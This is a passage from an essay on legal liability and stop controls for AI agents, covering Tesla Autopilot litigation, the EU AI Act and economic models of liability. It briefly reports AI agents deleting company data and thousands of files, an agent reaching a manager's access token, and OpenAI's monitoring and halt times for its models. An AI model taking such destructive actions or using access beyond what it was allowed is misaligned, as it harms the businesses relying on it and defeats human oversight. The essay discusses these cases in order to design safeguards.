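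Courts could still narrow the gap by treating data as property. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Victims of such attacks often have no contract with the developer, so they aren't bound by its liability caps or disclaimers, but they also can't bring a contract claim. The car rental firms were in much the same position that Saturday, because they had not chosen Cursor or Railway and had a contract only with PocketOS.

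## When a missing stop control or weak oversight creates liability

The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. Other failures last for hours, long enough for someone to step in. An agent that relists burnt heaters might carry on all night, and later buyers will ask why nobody stopped it after the first few sales.

In an American product case, a buyer whose heater caught fire would present the missing stop control as the reasonable alternative design that many states require. Her expert would have to describe a specific control, not just an off switch, and show that the developer could have built it at a reasonable cost. One example is software that suspends all listings once the agent has relisted three items whose buyers complained of smoke. The control must also be one that would have prevented her own fire. A pause after the third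 heater would have protected the buyer of the thirtieth, but the buyer of the first would need to propose a different control, such as a check before each listing.

### Machines that nobody could stop in time

Courts have decided many claims like this about factory machines. In *Micallef v. Miehle Co.* (1976), a New York printer saw a speck on the plate of a running press and tried to remove it with a piece of plastic. The press pulled in his hand, and the shut-off button was too far away for him to reach quickly. He knew the danger, but the press needed at least three hours to resume printing after a stop, so printers cleaned it while it ran. New York's highest court abandoned its old rule that manufacturers are not liable for obvious dangers, and ordered a new trial. The printer's main complaint was that the press had no guard, but his accident also shows that a stop button does little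 good if the operator can't reach it or would lose too much production time by using it. Similarly, a shop that loses a day's orders whenever it pauses its AI agent will hesitate to pause it.

In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), the packing panel of a garbage truck caught a Massachusetts worker's foot. One safer design was a dead-man control, which keeps a machine moving only while the operator holds it down. The state's highest court upheld a verdict for the worker, reasoning that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent. The Restatement (Third) takes a similar position. A warning is not enough in such cases because someone who works beside a machine all day will eventually slip, however well they know the risk.

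In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the manufacturer of a plastic-molding machine was not responsible for a worker's injury because the buyer had bypassed a working safety feature. The machine had a safety gate with an interlock that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. The buyer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production line, and the worker's hand went through the hole and into the molds.

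A developer would cite *Robinson* if the shop had removed a sensible pause from its agent. The developer would have more trouble if it had sold the agent without a pause and expected each shop to build its own. In *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), the manufacturer of a punch press argued that buyers customarily installed the safety devices. New Jersey's supreme court held that this custom did not excuse a manufacturer that could feasibly have installed a device itself.

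Some agents may have a stop control that is off by default. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine an AI app whose developer disables its safety features to make sign-up easier. They expect claimants to show the jury internal emails and test results, and to argue that the company "didn't have to design it this way". Claimants could win such a case more easily than one about a missing control, because the developer can hardly claim that a feature it had already built was infeasible.

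### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The nearest case involves a car with an automated system that a person was meant to supervise while it ran. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steered within the lane and controlled the speed. McGee still had to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator, raising the speed from 45 to 62 miles an hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

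The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence on supervision. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored enough warnings, it locked them out for the rest of the trip, which lawyers in the case called a "strikeout". McGee, the driver, had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

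Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel in the last 20 seconds. The claimants answered that this was the flaw, since he had a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor. Their expert Mary Cummings said that a system using facial recognition would have measured his attention better.

The other main evidence was that the software let McGee turn on automatic steering on a two-lane country road, although the owner's manual told drivers to use it only on highways and limited-access roads. General Motors already limited its system to suitable roads, but Tesla objected that the comparison was unfair because GM's customers could take their hands off the wheel. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit where such systems work and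 find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled earlier and was not a defendant, 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.57 million. Unlike *K.G.M.*, the case truly tested strict liability, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting Tesla.

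The verdict stands, but an appeals court may change it. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to set it aside (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

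Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The trial judge calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so the punitive award was well below it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the calculation should use only Tesla's share. That would limit the punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million.

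Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the claimants' experts wanted: limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. It added that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. This is a good answer on braking but a weaker one on the other two features, because a design can be defective for lacking just one feature, and GM already limited the roads where its system worked. The judge also held that meeting industry standards is only evidence that a product is sound. Florida claimants can also rely on the consumer-expectations test, which does not require them to identify an alternative design.

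Causation looks like the weakest part of the verdict. The claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and Cummings knew of no study showing that Autopilot makes drivers do this more often. The claimants relied instead on federal findings that the system's controls did not keep drivers attentive enough, and on McGee's testimony that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

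The Chamber of Commerce also objects that the verdict discourages safety features, because Tesla would have faced no such claim if it had sold a car without driver assistance. That is a legitimate concern if juries demand every conceivable safeguard. But a system that does most of the driving also gives people a reason to stop watching the road, and its manufacturer is well placed to notice when they do.

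Both victims were bystanders, who had accepted none of Tesla's warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts them with the claimant in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, a driver who had been drinking. The jury in that trial cleared Tesla. The woman whose kitchen burned is in the same position as the bystanders. If the agent's provider ignored three months of data showing that the shop's employee approved every listing within a second, her lawyer would compare that data to McGee's 23 strikeouts.

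### Duties after the sale

American law on what a seller must do after a sale mostly assumes that the seller can't see how the product is used. That is usually true for the manufacturer of a printing press, but Tesla could see how McGee used his car.

Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn customers of a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether the risk is substantial, whether the seller can identify the people at risk and they are likely to be unaware of it, whether a warning would reach them and be useful, and whether the danger justifies the burden of giving one. In an early case, *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), GM had learned that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail and told its dealers to repair them, but it did not tell the owners. One of the cars then crushed a mechanic's leg. Michigan's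 supreme court held that GM should have warned the owners.

Courts are much more reluctant to require a recall. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and did it carelessly. The same Michigan court held in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995) that the manufacturer of a metal-bending press had no duty to recall or repair it years after the sale. Finding and refitting old machines is expensive, and judges prefer to let regulators decide when to require it. German courts expect manufacturers to monitor their products in use, but they also hesitate to order refits. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer of unsafe electric care beds did not have to pay for refitting them, because a warning was enough in that case.

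These reasons barely apply to a company that hosts an agent, because it can watch the agent run and switch it off without retrieving anything from customers. The provider's ordinary duty of care covers the decision to keep the agent running, so a court would not need to treat a shutdown as a recall. Emailing a warning would rarely be enough when the provider could disable the dangerous function.

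Switching off the whole agent may be careless too. If the same agent reorders insulin for a pharmacy chain, a sudden halt could leave patients without it. The reasonable response may be to block listings and leave the rest running, which is possible only if the developer built separate controls. A developer that sold its software outright and has no remote access is closer to the press manufacturer, and may have done enough by sending a clear warning and offering an update. In the EU, such a developer is also liable for harm caused by a missing safety update if it still controls updates.

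### Evidence of later fixes

Tesla later updated Autopilot in a recall, and Cummings thought the new version would probably have prevented the crash by suspending McGee's use of it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually bars claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might delay repairs for fear of helping claimants. A claimant may still use the measure for another purpose, such as proving that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that.

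The rule covers only measures taken after the claimant's own injury, which matters a lot for an agent that changes every week. Suppose a relisted heater burns a kitchen in Ohio on March 3, the provider adds an automatic pause for its largest customers on March 10, and a second kitchen burns in Texas on March 20. Only the Texas claimant can use the pause to prove a defect, and she can also ask why the provider didn't give it to her shop.

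State rules vary on whether a claimant can use a later repair as evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court let a claimant in a strict liability case show that the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after his accident. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent provider with thousands of customers.

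### Industry practice on halting agents

In a negligence case, leaving out the stop control counts as a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant can also criticize how people ran the agent, for example if it had a stop button but nobody was on duty at night, or the night staff needed a manager's permission to press it.

A court may find that a whole industry has been too slow, as in the case of the tugs without radios. But her claim is easier if some company already does what she says the provider should have done. OpenAI has published unusually specific figures. According to TechSpot, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by its models, and that the activity must pause if staff cannot rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can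 stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay. Under the August timetable, about an hour could pass before anyone orders a halt. That would be soon enough for the heaters, because an agent that relists 40 in an eight-hour night does about five an hour, so the buyer of the thirtieth would be safe. It would be too slow to stop the Claude Code agent that erased 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Even if someone had ordered a halt the instant the deletions began, the agent, working at a steady pace, would have erased almost 17,000 files in 35 seconds. For harm that fast, it is better to limit what the agent can delete or to delay deletions, as Railway now does.

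OpenAI's figures also describe precautions for developing its most capable models, a different setting from a shop's returns desk. TechSpot reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A provider could reasonably argue that this is too much for a returns agent. A claimant could still cite the figures as evidence that a central halt is technically possible, and a button that withdraws the agent's permission to list goods should cost far less than monitoring all its reasoning.

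No binding standard appears to specify how quickly a commercial agent must stop. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents that recommends human approval at important points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards the following month. Machine builders have had detailed rules for decades. Under the international standard ISO 13850, an emergency stop must override every other function, and resetting it must not restart the machine. A court could adapt both rules to agents. Ending an OpenClaw agent's current task does not stop the agent, because it wakes up every 30 minutes.

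### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

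Suppose a private ambulance company starts using a newly released agent to rank emergency calls, a high-risk use, in January 2028, and the agent begins putting calls about chest pain last. A dispatcher notices within ten minutes but has no way to stop it, and a patient dies an hour later. The patient's family could argue that the developer broke Article 14. Because that article is partly meant to protect health and safety, a court that found a breach would presume under the directive that the agent was defective, unless the developer proved otherwise. The family would still have to connect the missing stop control to the death. The dispatcher's testimony would help, because it shows that someone would have used the control in time.

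If the patient had died in January 2027, the family could not have used this presumption. The postponed duties begin on December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and emergency calls, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an agent launched in 2026 could lawfully still run without a stop button after those dates.

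Despite the delay, the family could argue in court that the agent is defective because people are entitled to expect a way to halt software that decides who gets an ambulance. They would have to prove the defect or rely on another presumption. If an agent controls physical equipment, such as warehouse robots, other rules may apply sooner. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires emergency stops on most machines.

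### What human approval fails to prove

A company without a good stop control may point out that a person approved each risky step. But a log of approvals proves only that they came from someone's account. It does not prove that the person saw the buyer's complaint, had time to read it, knew enough to judge it or was free to say no. If the agent can find a manager's access token, as in the earlier example, the log may not even prove that a person was involved.

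In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supervising the car was looking at her phone. The NTSB blamed the employee's inattention, but it also criticized Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

Companies can measure whether an approval step works. Suppose the shop secretly adds 50 obviously unsafe listings to an employee's queue, with safeguards that keep them from going live, and she approves 46. Her review catches only 8% of the unsafe listings. Response times can also show a problem, since someone who spends two seconds on each listing isn't reading the return notes. This evidence might shift some of the blame to the shop, as McGee's inattention shifted most of it to him. But it would also count against a provider that could see the response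 times and kept describing the approval step as a safeguard.

### A checklist for stop controls

The following questions apply whether a lawyer is investigating an accident or a developer is trying to prevent one.

| Question | Good evidence | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Named people at the provider and the deployer, with someone on duty whenever the agent runs and free to act without permission | The only person with access is asleep |
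| How fast does it work? | The measured time from the first harmful action to the last | The company counts only from the halt order |
| Does it revoke credentials? | The agent's passwords and tokens stop working, along with those of any other agents it started | The model stops, but a script it launched keeps running |
| What half-finished work does it leave? | A list of incomplete actions and a safe way to finish or undo each | Nobody knows which payments went through |
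| Does anyone test it? | Regular drills on the current version, including while the agent is busy | The last test was before launch, several models ago |
| What do the logs show? | When the alarm sounded, who ordered the halt and what the agent did last, in records it cannot edit | The only account is the agent's own |

When an agent is stopped, its half-finished work is easy to overlook. Suppose someone halts a shop's agent after it has paid 300 of 500 refunds, but the agent records payments only at the end of the batch. When the shop restarts it, the agent finds no record of any refund and pays the first 300 buyers again. Machine builders distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first, and an agent may need both options. The shop could let the agent record the refunds it has paid before stopping, but it should immediately cut off an agent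 that is deleting files.

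## What each rule gives companies reason to build

A company deciding whether to build stop controls will probably compare their cost with the compensation it might otherwise have to pay. The Trump administration is counting on companies to make this comparison. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Whether they are right depends on which harms a company has to pay for and whether it can avoid paying by some cheaper means than building the controls.

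### Care and activity levels

Economists separate how carefully a company acts from its activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity it carries on. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out a simple model of both. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm an accident causes. More spending makes an accident less likely, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is

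x + p(x)h

and the best level of spending, x*, makes that total as small as possible.

In this model, strict liability means that the company pays for every accident it causes, whereas product law also requires a defect. The company's costs are then the same as society's, so it spends x*. Under negligence, suppose courts require exactly x*. A company that spends less has to pay for its accidents and ends up worse off than if it had spent x*. A company that spends more gains nothing, since x* already protects it from liability. The company therefore spends x* under negligence too. The Hand formula rests on the same reasoning. Both rules produce equally good precautions if courts make no mistakes.

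The rules differ in who pays for the harm that remains when a company is careful. Suppose a company gains b(z) from running its agents for z hours, with x and p(x) now measured per hour. Society does best when b(z) − z(x + p(x)h) is as large as possible. Under pure strict liability, the company maximizes the same quantity. Under negligence, a careful company pays for precautions but not for accidents, so it maximizes b(z) − zx* and runs the agents for too many hours.

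Courts could in theory ask whether a company should have run its agents less, but Shavell points out that courts would struggle to work out the right amount. A jury is much more likely to ask whether a shop's agent had a working alarm than whether the agent needed to relist goods at three in the morning.

The same problem affects any precaution that courts can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. An agent provider's equivalent might be how hard its engineers look for the cause of a near miss. Pure strict liability encourages such precautions without anyone having to identify them, because the court only needs to measure the harm.

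Customers can also prevent accidents. If Cursor had to pay for every deletion, PocketOS would have less reason to keep its own backups, so courts usually reduce or deny compensation to careless victims. This encourages customers to take precautions but not to limit their activity level, meaning how much they use agents. A careful customer who expects full compensation may still give an agent access to more systems than it should. According to Shavell, no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can get both sides' activity levels right. Making companies pay the state instead of the victims would solve this in theory, but it would leave victims uncompensated.

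The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest where reasonable care still leaves a lot of harm. But American courts limit the strict liability rule used for dynamite to uncommon activities. Shavell (2018) argues against this condition in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The model supports his argument, since nothing in it depends on how many companies do the same thing, and a common activity can do more harm in total. Even without the condition, an ordinary returns agent would not be dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

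### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 agents around the clock, for a total of 8.76 million agent-hours a year. If one harmful episode occurs per million agent-hours and each causes $500,000 of damage, the expected harm is $4.38 million a year. A stop control that costs $2 million a year and halts each episode after $50,000 of damage would cut the expected harm to $438,000 a year.

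The provider could also pay engineers $200,000 a year to investigate near misses, which would remove three quarters of the remaining harm. The table shows the provider's yearly costs, assuming that victims recover all their losses and that courts applying negligence require the stop control but never ask whether the provider investigated near misses.

| What the provider pays for | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Provider's total, pure strict liability | Provider's total, negligence |
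|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $4,380,000 | $4,380,000 | $4,380,000 |
| Stop control | $2,000,000 | $438,000 | $2,438,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Stop control and near-miss reviews | $2,200,000 | $109,500 | $2,309,500 | $2,200,000 |

Both rules give the provider a reason to build the stop control, but only strict liability gives it a reason to review near misses. The reviews cost $200,000 and prevent $328,500 of harm, but under negligence the provider would be spending that money to protect people it doesn't have to compensate. If a claimant's lawyer thought of the reviews and a court began to require them, the provider would have just as much reason to do them under negligence.

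The liability rule also affects the activity level, meaning how many agents the provider supplies. Suppose the provider could supply one more agent to a tiny shop, earning $80 a year after running costs, without spending more on safeguards. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the agent's expected harm of $109.50 a year, so it would lose money unless it raised the price. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes customers who pay such a higher price as buying insurance bundled with the product. Under negligence, the provider supplies the agent and keeps the $80, while other people bear an expected $438 of harm. These sums are small because the agents are fairly safe. If each episode did 100 times as much damage, the activity level would matter much more.

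Existing product liability law falls between the two columns. American design-defect claims resemble negligence so closely that they create much the same incentives. The EU directive is closer to pure strict liability, but a provider still pays nothing if its agent was not defective.

### When victims recover only a fifth of their losses

The table assumes victims are compensated in full, but they often cannot recover damages for lost data or income, and some never sue. Suppose victims recover only 20% of their losses.

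Without the stop control, the provider now expects to pay $876,000 a year under either rule. With it, the provider would pay $2 million under negligence and $2,087,600 under strict liability. So neither rule gives the provider a reason to build the control, even though the control would still save society $1.94 million a year.

The control would be worth building only if victims recovered at least about 46% of their losses under negligence, or about 51% under strict liability. The threshold is slightly lower under negligence because a careful provider escapes liability. That difference may disappear in practice, since courts often award only the losses that the missing precaution would have prevented. For an agent that mostly causes financial harm, the rules on recoverable losses may therefore affect safety more than the choice between product and service does.

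Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying each award by five. But American courts reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and do not award them simply because most victims receive no compensation.

### Reducing liability without reducing harm

A company may find it cheaper to change its legal position than to change its agent. Under the EU directive, for example, a provider's responsibility for new defects largely ends when it can no longer update the software, which gives it a reason to give up control. It could hand the agent to the shop and close the update channel, leaving the shop with software that nobody competent maintains. American negligence law creates a weaker incentive to do the same, since a provider's duties from running or monitoring an agent also end when it stops doing so.

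The directive limits the benefit of handing over an agent by keeping the provider liable for flaws that existed at the handover. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers of most software supplied to customers to fix security vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. A provider that hands over a successful agent may also lose its subscription income. Providers are probably most tempted to hand over old versions that a few customers still use.

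A negligence rule can also discourage companies from monitoring their agents. A record of earlier incidents helps a claimant prove that the harm was foreseeable, and may support punitive damages. Tesla's data on George McGee's 23 strikeouts came from its own monitoring. Under pure strict liability, a company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has less to fear from its own records, though it may still prefer that victims never trace the harm to its agent.

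Some evidence suggests that information about incidents leads to lawsuits. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied medical device failure reports that the US Food and Drug Administration kept out of its public database between 1999 and 2019, covering 100 product categories. They found that public access to such reports significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. This suggests that companies gain from keeping reports private, though it doesn't show that they stopped collecting them.

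A company that avoids monitoring its agents also takes legal risks. The lack of monitoring may itself be careless, and in the EU it can leave a provider unable to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. A legal minimum retention period for logs would deal with companies that routinely delete them before anyone complains.

Governments can also demand information directly. On October 9, 2026, the White House's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes offering companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would make their records less of a legal risk, but it would also remove the threat of paying compensation, so the audits would have to be good.

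Rules that divide fault give companies a reason to add a human approver who can take the blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver. Suppose the provider of the 1,000 agents persuades each shop to have an employee approve every listing, the approvals prevent no harm, and juries assign 67% of the fault to the shops. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider's expected liability without a stop control falls from $4.38 million to about $1.45 million. Building the control would then save the provider only $1.3 million in liability, less than the $2 million cost, so approvals that prevent no harm could make a working stop control unprofitable.

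This works only if the approver works for someone else, since a company must pay for its own employees' carelessness. The shops also have reason to object, because they pay the other 67%. Joint and several liability weakens the temptation, and the EU directive largely removes it by making the provider of a defective agent pay the victim in full, regardless of the shop's fault. Planting unsafe listings would test whether approvers catch them.

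### Companies that cannot pay

Neither rule works well against a company with few assets. Suppose a startup worth $5 million sells an agent that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million in injuries. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the startup can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year. It has no financial reason to buy a $1 million safeguard, even one that would prevent the accident. Strict liability may also encourage a large company to put its riskiest agents into a small subsidiary, because care alone would not protect the company from paying.

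Requiring companies to carry insurance, or to hold enough money to cover a serious accident, would help. The law could also make richer companies in the supply chain pay, as the EU directive does when a defective model makes an agent defective. But that can lead suppliers to withdraw, as happened with medical implants in the United States.

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants until its product began to break apart inside patients. It filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses, 1,605 people in all, then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill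 innovation?*).

DuPont then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers also withdrew. About 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to supply implant makers. Many of the rest demanded that buyers promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove they had enough insurance or other assets to do so.

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had both led to mass litigation, to see the effect on products nobody had complained about. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a loss of interest among patients is a less likely explanation. Patenting of the polymers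 did not fall significantly.

The economists estimate the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure doesn't subtract the injuries some of those devices would have caused, so it doesn't show whether the country was worse off overall. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, although the economists present this as an illustration, not a precise measure of the law's effect.

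Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could face a similar problem, because startups matter to the field and their harms are hard to predict. If several agent startups went bankrupt, the company that supplied their model could be sued in their place, as DuPont was. But it would have more reason than DuPont to stay in the market, because agents are an important source of income for model developers, whereas implants accounted for a negligible share of the polymer business. Rather than leave, a developer would probably raise its prices or forbid risky uses, such as ranking emergency calls.

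An exemption like the 1998 one would also be harder to justify for AI. DuPont sold a general material and left the testing to implant makers, but an agent's model may itself misread the buyer's note. Exempting the model's developer could remove the incentive for the company best able to correct the mistake.

### Insurance

Insurance gives companies the money to pay victims, but it can also weaken their reason to be careful. If a provider's premium is the same with or without a $2 million stop control, the provider pays for the control while the insurer gets most of the benefit. If the insurer charges $2.5 million less to providers that have the control, it is worth building. Insurance can weaken the reason to be careful under both liability rules, although strict liability probably creates more demand for insurance because even careful companies must pay. The usual remedies are inspections,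 premiums based on safety, and a deductible that leaves part of each loss with the company.

A good insurer could make up for some of the limits of negligence law. It can ask to see near-miss reviews before it sells a policy, whereas a court learns about them only if a claimant's lawyer finds out about them. But the insurer of a careful company also has little reason to demand reviews that prevent losses the company isn't liable for.

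Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available for general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to offer exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its own.

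Other companies have begun to sell AI cover separately. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in July 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard.

Exclusions could leave the shop uninsured and so less able to pay the burned customer, though they might also push it to demand better promises from its provider. The specialist policies are more promising for safety because they tie the price of cover to an inspection, but there is no good public evidence yet that they reduce accidents. They are also hard to price, because a car insurer can draw on millions of past accidents, while an agent may have run for a year and changed every week. One bad update could also harm customers of all 1,000 shops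 on the same night, so an insurer can't count on many policies without claims to offset a few losses.

### Evidence from scanners and device lawsuits

The implant study measured how liability affected the number of inventions, but not whether it made products safer. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), by the same economists, examined safety features directly by studying how manufacturers responded to heavy press coverage of radiation overdoses. In one case, disclosed in October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during CT brain scans because of a mistake in the scanner's settings.

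The economists compared patents from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories for controlling or reducing radiation with patents in 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine. After the scandal, each of the eight categories gained about 1.8 more patents a year than they would otherwise have expected, an increase of about 110%. The increase was only 36% when they used medical implants as the comparison and dropped companies that patented in both fields.

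Manufacturers added dose displays and alerts that warn staff when a dose is too high. They also returned to an old, slow method of constructing images, which can cut the dose by up to 90%. High-radiation procedures for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, fell by about 20% compared with other imaging. In Shavell's model, these are changes in both care and activity levels.

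But the liability rules had not changed. Galasso and Luo attribute the response to a change in how patients and hospitals perceived the risk. Hospitals may have wanted safer scanners partly because they feared lawsuits, but the study cannot separate that fear from concern for patients. The study does show that manufacturers can redirect research toward safety quite quickly when buyers demand it, which is also a reason to publicize accidents.

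The 2024 study by the same economists comes closer to testing liability itself. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, including 16 that faced mass litigation over nationally sold products, in 37 groups of lawsuits with 215,483 cases. While a group of lawsuits was in progress, typically for about seven years, the sued companies introduced new products in the affected category at a rate about 40% lower than before. Competitors in the category slowed too, but less. Introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the economists found no decline in patents or in introductions in other product categories.

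The devices that companies introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe reported failures than earlier ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that lawsuits made the devices safer. Products that attract thousands of claims are often unusually bad, so the next ones might have been better anyway. The economists also found that the companies appeared to devote more of their patents to safety problems, which is harder to explain as luck.

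Other research suggests that liability does not usually reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study in which large manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In earlier work, they found that device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' malpractice liability. The implant study may therefore describe an unusual case, in which liability fell on suppliers with little to gain from staying in the market.

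### What chatbot companies changed after lawsuits

AI companies have also added protections after people sued them. Character Technologies announced new safeguards for minors at about the time Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. In November 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued it on August 26, 2025, and released them by the end of September.

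The timing makes it plausible that the lawsuits contributed, but the companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including these two. California passed a companion chatbot law in October. Two US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before Character Technologies announced its restriction. Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation into its internal guidelines, which suggests that bad publicity can have a similar effect.

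It is also unclear how much the changes helped. An announcement of parental controls doesn't show how many parents use them or whether fewer children come to harm. A researcher could learn more by sending the same dangerous prompts to chatbots from companies that were sued and companies that weren't, before and after each lawsuit was filed. Internal emails about why a company acted would be even better evidence, but the Garcia case settled before a trial could make many of them public.

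### Is product liability worth its cost?

In Shavell's model, strict liability is the better way to control activity levels, but he is skeptical of product liability in practice. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that people overestimate its benefits by ignoring what would happen without it. Customers already avoid products they consider dangerous, regulators require many safety features, and health insurance pays many victims' bills, so only what liability adds to these should count as a benefit. They weigh that benefit against legal costs, which they estimate at more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

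They found little statistical evidence that product liability improves safety, and they conclude that it is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, such as cars and drugs. Between 1976 and 1986, liability and defense costs for makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million to $210 million. The fatal accident rate had already been falling for years, and it fell more slowly after the increase. A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 also found essentially no effect from product liability.

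In the example of the 1,000 agents, legal expenses could cancel the gain from strict liability. Strict liability led the provider to review near misses, which produced a net gain to society of $128,500 a year, but it also required the provider to pay victims $109,500. If legal expenses are $1 for each dollar paid to victims, only $19,000 of the gain is left, and at $1.20 there is a loss of $2,900. Under negligence, a careful provider pays no compensation in the model, although in reality it would still spend money defending itself.

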